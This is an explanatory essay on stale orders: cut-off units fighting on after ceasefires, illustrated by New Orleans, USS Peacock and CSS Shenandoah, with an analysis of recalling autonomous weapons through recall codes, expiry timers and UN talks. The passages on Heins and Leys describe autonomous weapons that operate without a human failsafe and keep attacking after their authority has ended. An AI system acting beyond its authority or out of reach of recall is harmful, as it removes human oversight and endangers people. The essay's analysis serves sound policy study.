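# Cut-off forces that fight on after a ceasefire or a changed mission, and how to recall autonomous weapons

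## What is a stale order, and why do cut-off units follow one?

A stale order is one that a military unit still follows after the war or mission behind it has ended, or after its issuer has withdrawn it. Armies have had this problem for as long as they have fought beyond the reach of a quick message. British troops attacked an American line outside New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after diplomats in Ghent had signed a peace treaty. Fifty years later James Waddell, captain of the Confederate raider CSS Shenandoah, kept burning American whaling ships after Robert E. Lee had surrendered the Confederacy's main army. The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda held out in the Philippines until 1974, 29 years after Japan's surrender. Radio and satellites, when they work, have since cut the delay from weeks to minutes. Jamming can bring the delay back, and armies are now developing weapons that can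 keep fighting with no link to anyone.

A unit that follows a stale order is usually a cut-off unit, meaning a crew, a group of soldiers or a machine that cannot exchange messages with its command. But some units can receive messages and fight on anyway, and some cut-off units fight on under orders that are still valid. Popular accounts tend to treat these cases as the same, although a better radio would help in only some of them.

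### What a ceasefire ends

*Ceasefires and IHL* (Menard, 2025), an information sheet from the American Red Cross, describes a ceasefire as a binding agreement that temporarily halts some or all hostilities, typically for a stated time and in a stated area. One side can also declare a ceasefire alone, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. An armistice is a formal agreement between armed forces that suspends hostilities over the whole theatre of war, usually for an indefinite time. A peace treaty legally ends a war, but a ceasefire or armistice does not, and a treaty may never follow. The Korean armistice dates from 1953, and North and South Korea are technically still at war, as EBSCO notes. A treaty may also need ratification, a state's formal acceptance of what its envoys have signed, before it takes effect, and the war can legally go on until then.

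Not everyone uses these terms the same way. Clapp (2023), in a glossary for the European Parliament, defines an armistice as an agreement that ends hostilities, while the Practical Guide defines it as only a suspension. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that the term "ceasefire" came into use after the Second World War, mainly among the press and politicians, and caused some confusion. In 2018 the UN Security Council called for "humanitarian pauses, days of tranquillity, localized ceasefires and truces" in Syria, and Chatham House found no indication that the Council meant different things by them.

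A soldier who hears the word "ceasefire" in a news broadcast still does not know whether it covers the unit's position, when it takes effect, or whether to stay put or go home. A recall order has to settle these questions. It withdraws the unit's authority to attack and tells the unit what to do next. A message that only withdraws the authority leaves armed people facing other armed people and guessing what to do.

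Autonomous weapons also need a recall order. These are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for radar emissions and dives onto the radar without an operator approving the attack. States have argued about the definition for years. A UN expert group's draft from December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, described a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The definition still covered a system if an operator had set its target parameters.

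The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, later explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations that the final wording depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, he told the committee preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November, states agreed to more talks but made no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

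Under the capability test, as in den Bosch reads it, a drone that an operator normally steers counts as autonomous if it can pick its own targets once jamming cuts the link. Such a drone starts to act alone at the moment it becomes a cut-off unit, when its orders can go stale. Den Bosch also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. An order against a class keeps producing new attacks, because "any enemy radar" covers a radar switched on an hour after the ceasefire as well as one switched on an hour before.

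### Why armies train units to carry on alone

An army could avoid most stale orders by forbidding its units to act without fresh instructions, but it would then be very easy to beat. Many armies instead practice mission command, which means giving subordinates a purpose and letting them choose the means. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), its manual on command and control, credits Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, with promoting the idea. Moltke held that no plan extends with certainty past the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he wanted orders to contain little besides the objective.

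In the American version, the commander writes a short statement of intent that gives the operation's purpose and the conditions that should hold when it ends. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it and act on it "without further orders" when the plan goes wrong. If their orders no longer suit the situation, they have a duty to adjust within that intent and to report when they can. The duty is stronger when they lose contact. Subordinates who would normally check with their commander before making such a change "must depart from their orders" if they cannot reach him.

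The Army illustrates this with the night of 9 July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers over Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked any nearby target that looked German or Italian. They tore down communications lines and set up roadblocks and ambushes, and German reports exaggerated their numbers by up to a factor of ten. Suppose Italy had signed its armistice that night instead of eight weeks later. No headquarters could have told those groups quickly, and the better they had absorbed their training, the longer they would have kept attacking Italian positions.

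Under mission command, a unit that understands its purpose should stop once that purpose is gone, but it has to know that the purpose is gone. The U.S. Army gives three examples of how orders cease to fit: the enemy does something unforeseen, a more serious threat appears, or a golden opportunity opens up. A unit can observe all three from where it stands, but it can't see that a ceasefire has been signed in a foreign capital.

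Other habits have the same effect. The Army expects subordinates to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander specifically denies permission. A cut-off unit hears nothing from its commander, and under this practice silence counts as consent. The manual also reprints a 1941 statement that "inaction and neglect of opportunities" deserve more severe censure than an error of judgment in acting.

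Judgment can also keep a cut-off unit from attacking. Leys retells the story of the Soviet submarine B-59, which had been out of contact with its command for two days in October 1962 when American warships dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. The officers had nuclear torpedoes and prior authority to use them, and they feared that a world war had already begun. This is the reverse of a stale order, because the unit was at peace and unsure whether it was at war. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, had received no new order, but he judged correctly that the Americans were not attacking and refused his consent.

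How much of this applies to machines is uncertain. *Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins, 2018), a paper by a US Air Force major at the Naval War College, proposes adapting mission command to autonomous weapons. Because an enemy can jam, hijack or track a control link, Heins argues that a weapon should be able to operate without one and act on its commander's intent, as a junior officer would. He concedes that this gives up the human failsafe, though he allows for a passive antenna that could receive an abort code. He responds to the worry that such weapons may behave unexpectedly by saying that soldiers do too, and that armies then take corrective action. But corrective action requires contact with the weapon, and his design removes most of that contact.

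Leys calls the ability to fight while disconnected "both a feature and a bug". His example is the CAPTOR, a sea mine that detects submarines and releases a torpedo at them. If a navy placed a weapon of this type in a shipping lane and lost contact with it before a ceasefire, the weapon might attack an enemy warship during peace talks. Like the paratroopers in Sicily, it is authorised to act alone, but it has no one on board who could object to an attack, as Arkhipov did.

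### Four steps between the decision and the last shot

Even a unit willing to stop takes time to do so. Someone has to issue the order, and someone has to deliver it. The receiver has to authenticate it, or check that it comes from a person entitled to send it. Then the unit has to obey.

In an invented case, two governments agree at noon to stop fighting immediately. One of them has a patrol behind the other's lines, which turns on its radio only at 06:00 and 18:00 so that the enemy cannot locate it.

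| Step | What happens | Clock | Time added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issuing | The ministry drafts the order; headquarters encrypts and sends it | 12:00 to 13:30 | 1 h 30 min |
| Delivering | The patrol switches on its radio at the next fixed time | 13:30 to 18:00 | 4 h 30 min |
| Authenticating | Headquarters has changed its codes since the patrol left, so the patrol leader wants confirmation from a second station | 18:00 to 19:15 | 1 h 15 min |
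| Obeying | A runner walks to an ambush team two kilometres away | 19:15 to 20:00 | 45 min |

At 19:50 the ambush team, which the runner has not yet reached, destroys a truck. Nobody has disobeyed an order. A radio that was always on would have shortened the delay by four and a half hours, to three and a half. The steps also repeat inside the unit, because the runner has to carry the order to the ambush team and the team has to decide whether to believe him, which is easy in this case because they recognize him.

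For any unit *i*, the delay is the sum

T_i = issuing + delivering_i + authenticating_i + obeying_i

and the guns are silent across the whole force only after the largest T_i has run out. A headquarters company that stops at 13:35 does nothing for the driver of the truck. Negotiators can allow for this by setting a start time later than the slowest unit needs. They can also write in a grace period, time for the news to travel before acts of war count as breaches. Had the two governments agreed on 20:00 instead of "at once", the truck would have been an ordinary loss of war.

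An autonomous weapon's software can check a recall code in a fraction of a second and stop the weapon about as fast, unless a torpedo is already in the water. But a weapon with an outdated key will reject a genuine recall every time, whereas a patrol leader with an old code sheet can ask again or recognise a voice. The recall may also never arrive, which is the reason for proposing an expiry timer that ends the weapon's authority to attack after a set time unless someone renews it.

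### Five ways to fight past the end

Some cut-off units follow a stale order because they haven't heard that it changed. Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck's German force in East Africa took the town of Kasama on 13 November 1918, two days after the armistice in France, and stopped when the news arrived. When late delivery is the only problem, the remedy is more and faster channels of communication, or an order that expires by itself where no channel is reliable.

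A unit that has heard only part of the news is harder to help. Waddell read in captured newspapers that Lee had surrendered and that the Confederate president meant to fight on. Extra channels can add to the confusion, because each may bring another fragment. Such a unit needs one complete message stating which forces have stopped, since when, and what its own orders now are.

Onoda got plenty of news that the war had ended, but he took it for enemy deception. More leaflets do not help a soldier who thinks they are a trick. He needs a messenger or sign he already trusts, ideally one his commanders arranged before he left. Leys describes the Japanese holdouts as soldiers who "were unaware (or did not believe)" that the war had ended. The strategic effect is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to whoever has to bring the soldiers in, because news alone will not recall a soldier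 who does not believe it.

Other units hear the news, believe it and fight on. In mid-May 1945, days after Germany's surrender, Axis troops at Poljana in Slovenia fought Yugoslav Partisans because they wanted to reach British lines and surrender there. They were acting for their own reasons rather than following a stale order, so better communications would not have stopped them. Safer terms of surrender, discipline from their own commanders or superior force might have.

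Sometimes the order is still legally valid. The battle of New Orleans was fought while the war was still on, although diplomats had already signed a peace treaty. Under its terms, hostilities would end only once both governments had ratified it, which was still weeks away. Leys places the battle in peacetime, as popular accounts often do, by counting from the signing. With faster news, both generals would have learned that they were still at war. The people who draft a peace agreement can prevent this by making the fighting stop at signature or arranging a truce until ratification.

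### When the mission changes and the war goes on

An order can also go stale in the middle of a war, and following it may then harm the unit itself. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge until dawn so a division can withdraw, and the division is clear by midnight. If the company never receives the message releasing it, it spends six hours defending a bridge its side no longer needs, and by morning the enemy may be on both banks. Friendly artillery may also shell the bridge if the gunners believe everyone has left.

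Mission command works better here than in a ceasefire. The company can see the empty road behind it and work out that its job is done, and the U.S. Army expects subordinates to use their delegated authority this way when events make their orders irrelevant or communications fail. A drone circling over an enemy-held road, with orders to attack any vehicle on it, has only its order to guide it. If friendly troops capture the road that afternoon, the order will cover their vehicles too.

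## Was the Battle of New Orleans fought after the war had ended?

Britain and the United States were still at war when British troops attacked the American line, 15 days after the envoys signed a peace treaty and 40 days before it came into force. Many accounts wrongly place the battle after the war. For example, the introduction to the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)* puts the victory of Andrew Jackson, the American general, "after the official peace", although the same page includes a transcript of the article that made peace depend on ratification.

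### The dates

| Date | Event | Days after signing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 December 1814 | Envoys sign the treaty at Ghent | 0 |
| 31 December | Britain ratifies | 7 |
| 2 January 1815 | A ship leaves for America with the treaty | 9 |
| 8 January | Battle of New Orleans | 15 |
| 11 February | The treaty reaches New York | 49 |
| 14 February | The treaty reaches Washington | 52 |
| 16 February | The Senate approves it | 54 |
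| 17 February | President Madison ratifies; the two sides exchange ratifications at 11 p.m. | 55 |
| 18 February | Madison proclaims the peace | 56 |

Some sources give other dates, most of which can be checked against an annotated edition of *The Treaty of Ghent* that describes the documents in the official file. The American Battlefield Trust's *The Treaty of Ghent* and the National Park Service's *War's End* both date the British ratification to 27 December, but the British instrument in the file is dated 31 December. The National Park Service's *The Treaty of Ghent* says Congress ratified the treaty on 15 February and the war ended on the 18th. In fact, the Senate received the treaty on the 15th, and Madison issued his proclamation on the 18th. A certificate signed by the British envoy Anthony St John Baker records the day and hour when ratifications were exchanged. *Peace and Amity (Treaty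 of Ghent)*, a second official text, also dates the treaty's entry into force to 17 February.

The battle came before the end of the war, whichever of these dates marks that end, because no copy of the treaty reached the United States until 11 February.

The envoys signed the treaty in triplicate in case a copy was lost on the way, as the American envoys explained to their Secretary of State the next day. One American secretary landed at New York with a copy on 11 February, and another reached Annapolis with a second original on the 13th. If the first ship had sunk, the news would have arrived about two days later.

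### The battle and its losses

Edward Pakenham, the British commander, joined his army nine miles from New Orleans on Christmas Day, the day after the signing. According to The War of 1812 Magazine's *Instructions to Major-General Sir Edward Pakenham for the New Orleans Campaign* (2011), he had some 5,400 men for the 8 January assault. Jackson had 4,000 men in an excellent defensive position, with 650 yards of open ground in front of it. Pakenham wanted a detachment to capture an American battery across the Mississippi first and turn its guns on Jackson's line. The detachment crossed late, but he attacked anyway. He was mortally wounded when he went forward to encourage his troops, and his successor called off the attack.

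World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of New Orleans* puts American losses at 71 men and British losses at more than 2,000, over a third of the attacking force. The Associated Press (2015) breaks down the British figure into nearly 300 dead and almost six times as many wounded, captured or missing.

The two sides fought on land again after New Orleans. The British fleet sailed east along the Gulf coast, and on 8 February troops attacked Fort Bowyer, which guarded the entrance to Mobile Bay. Klein (2015) recounts in *6 Myths About the Battle of New Orleans* that the fort's commander surrendered three days later, after thirteen British soldiers and one American had died. The treaty reached New York on the day of the surrender, but the war did not end until six days later, so this battle was also fought in wartime.

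### Why the signature did not stop the fighting

Under Article 1, hostilities were to cease "as soon as this Treaty shall have been ratified by both parties". The British had asked for this because, according to the American envoys, they feared that the Americans might approve only part of the treaty and ask for changes to the rest while enjoying a ceasefire. Baker therefore carried the British ratification across the Atlantic with instructions, according to the National Park Service, to stop hostilities only if the Americans ratified without changes. The American Battlefield Trust adds that the British meant the condition to press Washington to accept quickly.

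Pakenham also had orders for this situation. Earl Bathurst, the British war secretary, wrote to him in secret on 24 October 1814, two months before the signing. If Pakenham heard during the campaign that envoys had signed a peace treaty and sent it to America, he should keep fighting until he had "official information that The President has actually ratified the Treaty". Until then he was to treat the end of the war as doubtful. He should take any chance of a notable success but not risk serious loss for a small advantage.

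So even if a fast ship from Ghent had brought Pakenham news of the treaty in time, he would still have had the authority to attack. He might have decided against it, since a general who knows that peace is probably weeks away has less reason to send his men across 650 yards of open ground. But New Orleans was a large prize, and Bathurst's letter left the decision to him.

Bathurst also addressed authentication by promising that "a Person will be duly authorized" to tell Pakenham of the ratification, so a rumour or an American newspaper would not be enough. That person seems to have been Baker. When he landed in New York, *Niles' Weekly Register* reported that he would notify the British fleets and armies in that part of the world once the president and Senate had approved the treaty.

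In 2015 the Associated Press presented Pakenham's secret orders as a big discovery by the military historian Ronald Drez, although The War of 1812 Magazine had printed them four years earlier. Drez said the orders told Pakenham to ignore any peace treaty and keep fighting. He left out that Bathurst wanted Pakenham to stop once he had official word that a treaty had been ratified, not just signed.

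### Was the battle needless?

People have long argued about the date because of what it seems to imply about the battle's value. In 1927 the Tennessee legislature, annoyed that school histories called Jackson's victory needless, set up a commission to investigate. Its chairman published the findings in *Battle of New Orleans* (Folk, 1935), which quoted the ratification clause, counted the forty days and concluded that every textbook then approved for Tennessee's public schools was wrong.

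Folk was right about the date. He also argued that Britain would have kept Louisiana if Pakenham had won, because it had never accepted Napoleon's sale of the territory to the United States in 1803. This argument is weaker, because Article 1 required each side to return all territory taken from the other, including anything taken after the signing. A British government that denied the American title could perhaps have argued that Louisiana was never American territory to return. But in another secret letter of 24 October, Bathurst told Pakenham that he had no authority to promise the inhabitants independence or a return to Spanish rule. Bathurst expected them to hesitate before helping the British, since a peace might oblige them to submit to the United States again. He hoped only that they would put up with British possession "during the War". He was therefore probably not set on keeping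 Louisiana, though a victory might have changed his mind.

Critics can fairly call the battle of 8 January pointless, because the treaty would have required Britain to return New Orleans if it had captured the city. That criticism doesn't depend on the war having ended, since a battle can be pointless and still lawful.

### What survives of Leys's analogy

In what Leys calls the "Battle of New Orleans" problem, a cut-off autonomous weapon keeps fighting after hostilities have ceased. Leys dates the peace from the signing of the treaty, but the British had specifically refused to treat the signing as a ceasefire.

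Leys makes a second slip when he applies the analogy. He suggests that his mine in the shipping lane might, like Jackson's forces, attack "under the mistaken assumption that hostilities were ongoing". Jackson's forces were right that hostilities were ongoing, and it was the British who attacked, as Leys himself says two pages earlier.

A peace treaty had been signed before the battle, but neither army knew. More than 2,000 men became casualties while the treaty was on a ship. Weapon designers can learn from this case about the danger of slow news, but also about the danger of stopping too early. Suppose Pakenham had commanded machines programmed to hold fire at the first authentic report of a signed treaty. They would have stopped while Jackson's army was still entitled to attack them, and if the Senate had then demanded amendments, Britain would have had to restart its campaign. A weapon's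 authority to fight must end with the event that ends the fighting under the agreement, which in 1815 was ratification.

Leys's problem did occur in 1815, but at sea, where ships kept fighting for months after ratification.

### Grace periods at sea

Article 2 required both governments to send out orders to cease hostilities as soon as the treaty was ratified. The negotiators at Ghent knew that these recall orders would take months to reach some ships. To settle disputes between captors and owners over merchant ships taken in the meantime, the treaty set grace periods for different waters. Each side had to return any ship or cargo it captured after the period for those waters had ended. By implication, captors could keep what they had taken earlier.

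| Waters | Grace period | Last day, counted from 17 February 1815 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coast of North America from 23° to 50° north, and the Atlantic out to 36° west | 12 days | 1 March |
| Rest of the North Atlantic, the British and Irish Channels, the Gulf of Mexico, the West Indies | 30 days | 19 March |
| The North Seas, the Baltic, the Mediterranean | 40 days | 29 March |
| South Atlantic, down to the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 days | 18 April |
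| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 days | 18 May |
| All other parts of the world | 120 days | 17 June |

The list roughly reflects how fast news travelled from Washington in 1815. It applied regardless of what a captain knew, so the courts did not have to decide when a particular crew had heard of the peace, which would often have depended on one captain's word against another's.

The allowance covered only property. Article 1 required hostilities to cease at ratification, on land and at sea, with no extra days. A captain who attacked on the twentieth day of a thirty-day period could keep his prize, but he had still fought a battle in peacetime, and the treaty made no provision for anyone he killed. Later law dealt more directly with the duty to notify troops.

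Theodore Roosevelt, in the chapter *Concluding Operations* of his history of the naval war, wrote that the fighting at sea went on much as before until the news reached the cruisers. USS Constitution captured two British warships, Cyane and Levant, near Madeira on 20 February, three days after ratification, in waters with a thirty-day allowance. No messenger could have crossed half the Atlantic in three days.

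On 23 March the American sloop Hornet captured HMS Penguin off Tristan da Cunha, a remote island in the South Atlantic. The island lies at about 37° south, just beyond the latitude of the Cape, so the limit there was 90 days instead of 60. The fight came on day 34, within either limit. This fight fits Leys's problem better than New Orleans does, because hostilities had already ended under the treaty and the two ships fought anyway.

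The case of the British merchant ship Hercules shows how mechanically the rule worked. An American privateer captured her east of Barbados on 24 February, a week after ratification and well within the thirty days allowed in those waters. The British schooner Canso recaptured her on 9 March, 20 days after ratification, off Abaco in the Bahamas, where the limit was twelve days and had expired on 1 March. The recapture was therefore invalid, and the American capture stood. Hercules went to Nassau, where the British were to hand her over to the Americans.

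### USS Peacock and the Nautilus

The last fight came on 30 June 1815. Lewis Warrington, captain of the American sloop Peacock, had left New York on 23 January, 19 days before the treaty arrived there, to raid British trade in the Indian Ocean. By June his ship was alone in the Sunda Strait, between Java and Sumatra. Peacock was flying British colours when it met the Nautilus, a smaller East India Company brig, off Anyer on the Java side.

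Charles Boyce, who commanded the Nautilus, had just received official confirmation of the peace. The USS Constitution Museum (2015) recounts that he sent an officer across in a boat to share the news with what he took for a British ship. Warrington took the boat's crew prisoner, along with the crew of a second boat that had come from the shore. The prisoners told him that the war was over and that they could prove it with President Madison's proclamation. Warrington hesitated, then hailed the Nautilus and ordered Boyce to haul down his colours. When Boyce refused, Warrington opened fire. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Peacock (Sloop-of-War)* reports fifteen killed and wounded on the Nautilus; Peacock had no losses.

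Accounts differ on what Warrington believed. The Naval History and Heritage Command says he suspected a ruse. Warrington said he thought the talk of peace was a trick to let the Nautilus escape under the guns of the fort at Anyer. He denied that the officer from the boat had told him of the peace before going below as a prisoner, but the officer insisted that he had. The USS Constitution Museum thinks Warrington was determined to "have a little brush" with the British whatever they told him.

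Some suspicion was reasonable. The news came from the enemy, who stood to gain if Warrington believed it, and Warrington was himself using his flag to deceive. But he had much heavier guns than Boyce and two boatloads of prisoners to question. He could have asked Boyce to send the proclamation across before demanding a surrender, at the risk of letting a small brig get away. He did accept Boyce's documents after the fight. The news had reached him in time, so unless he believed it and fired anyway, the failure was in authenticating it.

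By 30 June, day 133, Warrington was 13 days past even the treaty's longest grace period, 120 days. His limit was 90 days, because Java lies south of the equator, and it had passed on 18 May. On 13 June he had captured the merchant ship Union with a cargo of sugar. He could have kept her under a 120-day limit, but the 90-day limit required him to return her to her owners, and he had already burned her.

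The treaty's grace period for these waters was also too short. If Boyce received official word only at the end of June, the news had taken more than 120 days to reach him, even though he was sailing between friendly ports. An American raider that stayed away from British harbours would normally hear later still. The treaty set grace periods by a ship's location, although how soon her captain heard the news depended on whom he met.

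Warrington gave the Nautilus back the next day and insisted he had been right. A court of inquiry in Boston agreed a year later. Boyce had taken a grapeshot through the body and a cannonball in the right knee, and surgeons amputated his leg. The East India Company awarded him a pension, which he drew until 1878.

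## Why did CSS Shenandoah keep burning ships after news of Lee's surrender?

James Waddell kept burning American whalers because the news he got in June 1865 was incomplete and he distrusted the people who brought it. He heard the first reports from men he had just taken prisoner, who had no proof that the war was over. Warrington had also heard first reports of peace from new prisoners, in the Sunda Strait fifty years before, but they offered him proof. Waddell stopped on 2 August, when a British captain told him that the whole Confederacy had fallen.

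### A cruise against the whaling fleet

The Confederacy started the war with almost no navy, so it bought a few fast cruisers abroad to attack the North's merchant shipping. William Whittle, the Shenandoah's first lieutenant, explained in *The Cruise of the Shenandoah* (1907) that none of them had gone after the American whaling fleet. The whalers earned a lot of money and worked in remote seas. James Bulloch, the Confederate naval agent in Liverpool, secretly bought a British steamer to hunt them. In orders quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *A Confederate Raider Fired the Final Shots of the Civil War*, he told Waddell that the ultimate aim was "the destruction of the New England whaling fleet". He also warned Waddell to expect "isolation from the aid and comfort of your countrymen".

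Waddell left Melbourne on 18 February 1865. Apart from a stop at Pohnpei, an island in Micronesia, he did not enter another port until November. He captured four whalers at Pohnpei on 1 April and was still there on 9 April, when Lee surrendered at Appomattox. Union troops captured Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, on 10 May. Waddell had not heard of either event when he captured his next ship, the Abigail, in the Sea of Okhotsk on 27 May.

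### What the June newspapers reported

The first news came on 22 June, in the Bering Sea, when Waddell captured the whaler William Thompson. Her captain told Waddell's officers of Lincoln's assassination. They also saw San Francisco newspapers, some dated as late as 22 April, that printed letters in which Lee and the Union general Ulysses Grant arranged the surrender. In *The Final Gun*, the historian Dwight Hughes quotes that day's entries from three private journals. Whittle had expected Richmond, the Confederate capital, to fall, but he wrote of Lee's surrender, "I do not believe one single word." Charles Lining, the ship's surgeon, asked himself how he could help believing it after reading the letters. Midshipman John Mason thought there must be some truth in it and worried about his family.

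The ship then crossed the 180th meridian, which gave the crew a second 22 June, and took three more whalers. Jonathan Hawes, captain of the Milo, told Waddell that the war was over. According to *North Carolina Troops, 1861-'65*, Waddell demanded documentary evidence, which Hawes could not produce. The captain of the Jireh Swift thought the war was still on but expected the South to give in eventually.

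On 23 June Waddell captured the Susan Abigail, a trading vessel from San Francisco. Her newspapers went up only to 17 April, so their news was older than what he had already received. Some reported Lee's surrender, but others reported that Lee had joined another Confederate army in North Carolina and fought an indecisive battle there. Waddell also found a proclamation that Davis had issued from Danville, Virginia, after fleeing Richmond, promising to carry on the war with renewed vigour. Two of the Susan Abigail's men enlisted on the Shenandoah and told Whittle not to put much faith in the bad news.

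Whittle recalled that the officers knew the South had suffered great reverses, but "at no time did we feel a more imperative duty" to go on with their work. This partial news made them more dangerous than no news would have, because if the South was losing, it needed their help more than ever. They would have reason to stop only if it had already lost.

On 28 June, near the Bering Strait, Waddell found ten whalers close together. Ice had holed one of them, the Brunswick, and the others had gathered to help her and buy her stores. He approached under an American flag and took all ten. These and another whaler he had caught earlier that day were his last captures. He burned nine of the eleven and sent his prisoners to San Francisco in the other two.

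The ship's log, as summarised in *North Carolina Troops, 1861-'65*, has 38 captured vessels worth $1,172,223. Waddell destroyed 32 and released six on bond, which means that he let a ship go in return for a promise that her owners would pay the Confederacy her value. The North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources, in *A Civil War Surrender Six Months After Appomattox*, puts his prisoners at more than 1,000. About two thirds of the captures came after Lee's surrender:

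| Event | Date in 1865 | Captures afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee surrenders | 9 April | 25 |
| Union troops capture Davis | 10 May | 25 |
| Waddell's officers read the first newspapers | 22 June | 22 |
| They read the Susan Abigail's newspapers | 23 June | 18 |
| Waddell meets the Barracouta | 2 August | 0 |

### Was Waddell right to go on?

In April the captain's reading of the news would have been sound. Lee had surrendered only his own army, and the Confederate generals Joseph Johnston, Richard Taylor and Edmund Kirby Smith still had forces in the field. *The Confederacy and the Transvaal* (1901), a paper comparing the South's position with that of the Boers fighting Britain, calls further resistance at that point "certainly practicable". In Europe, many people assumed the North could never conquer the South.

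But when Waddell read the Susan Abigail's newspapers in late June, the latest was 67 days old. Johnston, Taylor and Kirby Smith had all surrendered since it was printed. The last Confederate force on land, a battalion of Cherokee, Seminole and Osage soldiers under Stand Watie, surrendered the day Waddell captured the ship. He had no way to know any of this. But he did know that the Confederacy had lost its capital and, if the reports were true, its main army by the middle of April, and he might have asked how likely the Confederacy was to have lasted until the end of June.

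Davis issued his proclamation on 4 April, five days before Lee surrendered. He was responding to the loss of Richmond, which he thought would leave his forces "free to move from point to point", and he presumably expected Lee's army to do much of the moving. Whittle, writing 42 years later, remembered the proclamation as Davis's answer to the surrender. If the officers read it that way at the time, they mistook a promise made before the surrender for a decision to fight on despite it.

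Waddell could have hedged by bonding his captures, which meant releasing each ship in return for a promise that its owners would pay the Confederacy if it won the war. If the Confederacy had already fallen, the bonds would be worthless and the owners would still have their ships. But a bonded ship could go back to whaling, and Bulloch had ordered Waddell to destroy the fleet. Waddell burned 15 of the 18 ships he took after the Susan Abigail and bonded the other 3, which he used to carry away prisoners.

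Waddell turned south on 29 June, giving ice as one reason. Hughes suspects that the bad news had also made him nervous about going on without confirmation. But Whittle writes that they headed for the California coast hoping to catch more ships, including the steamers between San Francisco and Panama. NCpedia's *Shenandoah CSS* also reports that Waddell planned to attack shipping at San Francisco.

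### What the Barracouta added

On 2 August Waddell stopped the Barracouta, a British merchant ship 13 days out of San Francisco. When his boarding officer asked for news of the war, her captain said it had been over since April. Some accounts give the date as 3 August. William Temple, a seaman, said in an affidavit that Waddell told the crew the news that day. The affidavit is enclosed in *Mr. Adams to Mr. Seward*, a despatch from Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London.

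The Barracouta's newspapers came from an enemy port, like the Susan Abigail's, but they were two weeks old instead of two months and reported the surrender of the other armies and the capture of President Davis. Waddell could no longer suppose that another army was still fighting or that Davis still wanted him to fight. He also trusted the messenger more, since a British captain had no whaling ship to protect. In a letter to the British foreign secretary, which The Spectator quoted on 18 November 1865, Waddell wrote of the news that he "would have given to it little consideration" if an Englishman had not confirmed it.

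Waddell stopped the same day. Emerging Civil War's *Ending The War* quotes the log, where Lieutenant Dabney Scales wrote that all attempts to destroy American shipping "will cease from this date". Whittle disarmed the crew and stowed the guns in the hold.

The officers now feared that they would hang. Mason wrote in his journal that they were a ship with no government, "a novel position!" Any nation could try pirates who fell into its hands, and the officers had burned about two dozen ships for a state that no longer existed. Northerners had called them pirates even during the war, so Whittle did not expect a fair trial in an American court. Waddell decided to surrender to Britain and sailed about 17,000 miles to Liverpool without stopping, refusing a petition from some of his officers to land at Cape Town.

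Waddell anchored near HMS Donegal on the morning of 6 November, 211 days after Lee's surrender. *Captain James Waddell of CSS Shenandoah* (Emerging Civil War, 2025) recounts that a lieutenant from the Donegal came aboard with "official intelligence" that the war was over, and Waddell lowered his flag at about ten o'clock. Two days later the British released everyone who was not a British subject. Many of the crew were British subjects, often with English, Scottish or Irish accents, but they all claimed another nationality.

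### Did he believe what suited him?

Two British papers immediately suspected that Waddell had chosen not to believe the reports. The Times compared him to those who are blind because they won't see, and asked why he had not run into the nearest neutral harbour to check the reports (article enclosed with another dispatch, *Mr. Adams to Mr. Seward*, 10 November 1865). Waddell had said that he received no reliable information until August, and The Spectator commented that he no doubt meant "information on which he chose to rely".

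Waddell made this worse by overstating his case when he told the foreign secretary that until 2 August he had known nothing of "the reverses sustained by our arms in the field" or of the fall of his government. His officers had been writing about Richmond and Lee in their journals since 22 June, which disproves the first claim, but the second is probably true. He also had a motive to keep going. When the captain of a captured whaler asked to keep some of his $90, Waddell refused, saying "your people have beggared me and my family".

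The Americans wanted a witness who could show that Waddell had known, and they found Temple. He swore that the Susan Abigail's captain and crew had told them that Lee had surrendered and the war was over. The American consul at Liverpool counted nineteen captures after this warning, one more than in the table, probably because he included the Susan Abigail. Temple also said that she was 28 days out of San Francisco. If so, she sailed in late May, about two weeks after Davis's capture, and Waddell should have taken her crew's news seriously. But Whittle says she left in April, which fits the dates of her newspapers. Temple's dates are unreliable, since he puts the stop at Pohnpei a month too early.

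The British government's legal advisers, the Law Officers, considered the affidavit in January 1866 and advised against a prosecution for piracy. They pointed out that nothing printed or written seemed to have confirmed what the prisoners told Waddell, but the journals show that newspapers had confirmed Lee's surrender, though not the end of the war. Their stronger argument was that a jury might doubt Waddell had believed a report he must have thought highly improbable. If he had not believed it, he lacked the guilty intent required for a conviction.

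Whittle's weaker defence was that eight men from the captured whalers had enlisted on the Shenandoah, which he took as a sign that they didn't think the war was over. But Temple said the officers put prisoners in irons and then offered them freedom and good wages if they joined, so the men could have enlisted whatever they thought about the war.

The American whaling captain E. R. Ashley also dismissed unwelcome news. When a French whaler warned him about the Shenandoah, he called the warning "a damned French trick" to beat him to the whales. He fled the next day, when he saw ships burning.

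The best evidence in Waddell's favour is that he stopped on 2 August, while he was still looking for ships to attack. He could have dismissed the Barracouta's newspapers as Northern lies, as Whittle had dismissed the earlier ones. But by then he risked hanging if he went on, so he also had a selfish reason to believe the news. In June he was probably unsure whether the war was over, chose to assume it wasn't, and made little effort to find out. The United States sought compensation from Britain, and in 1872 the Geneva Tribunal of Arbitration, in its *Arbitration Award and Despatch*, held Britain responsible, by three votes to two, for everything the ship had done after leaving Melbourne.

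### A recall from a government that no longer existed

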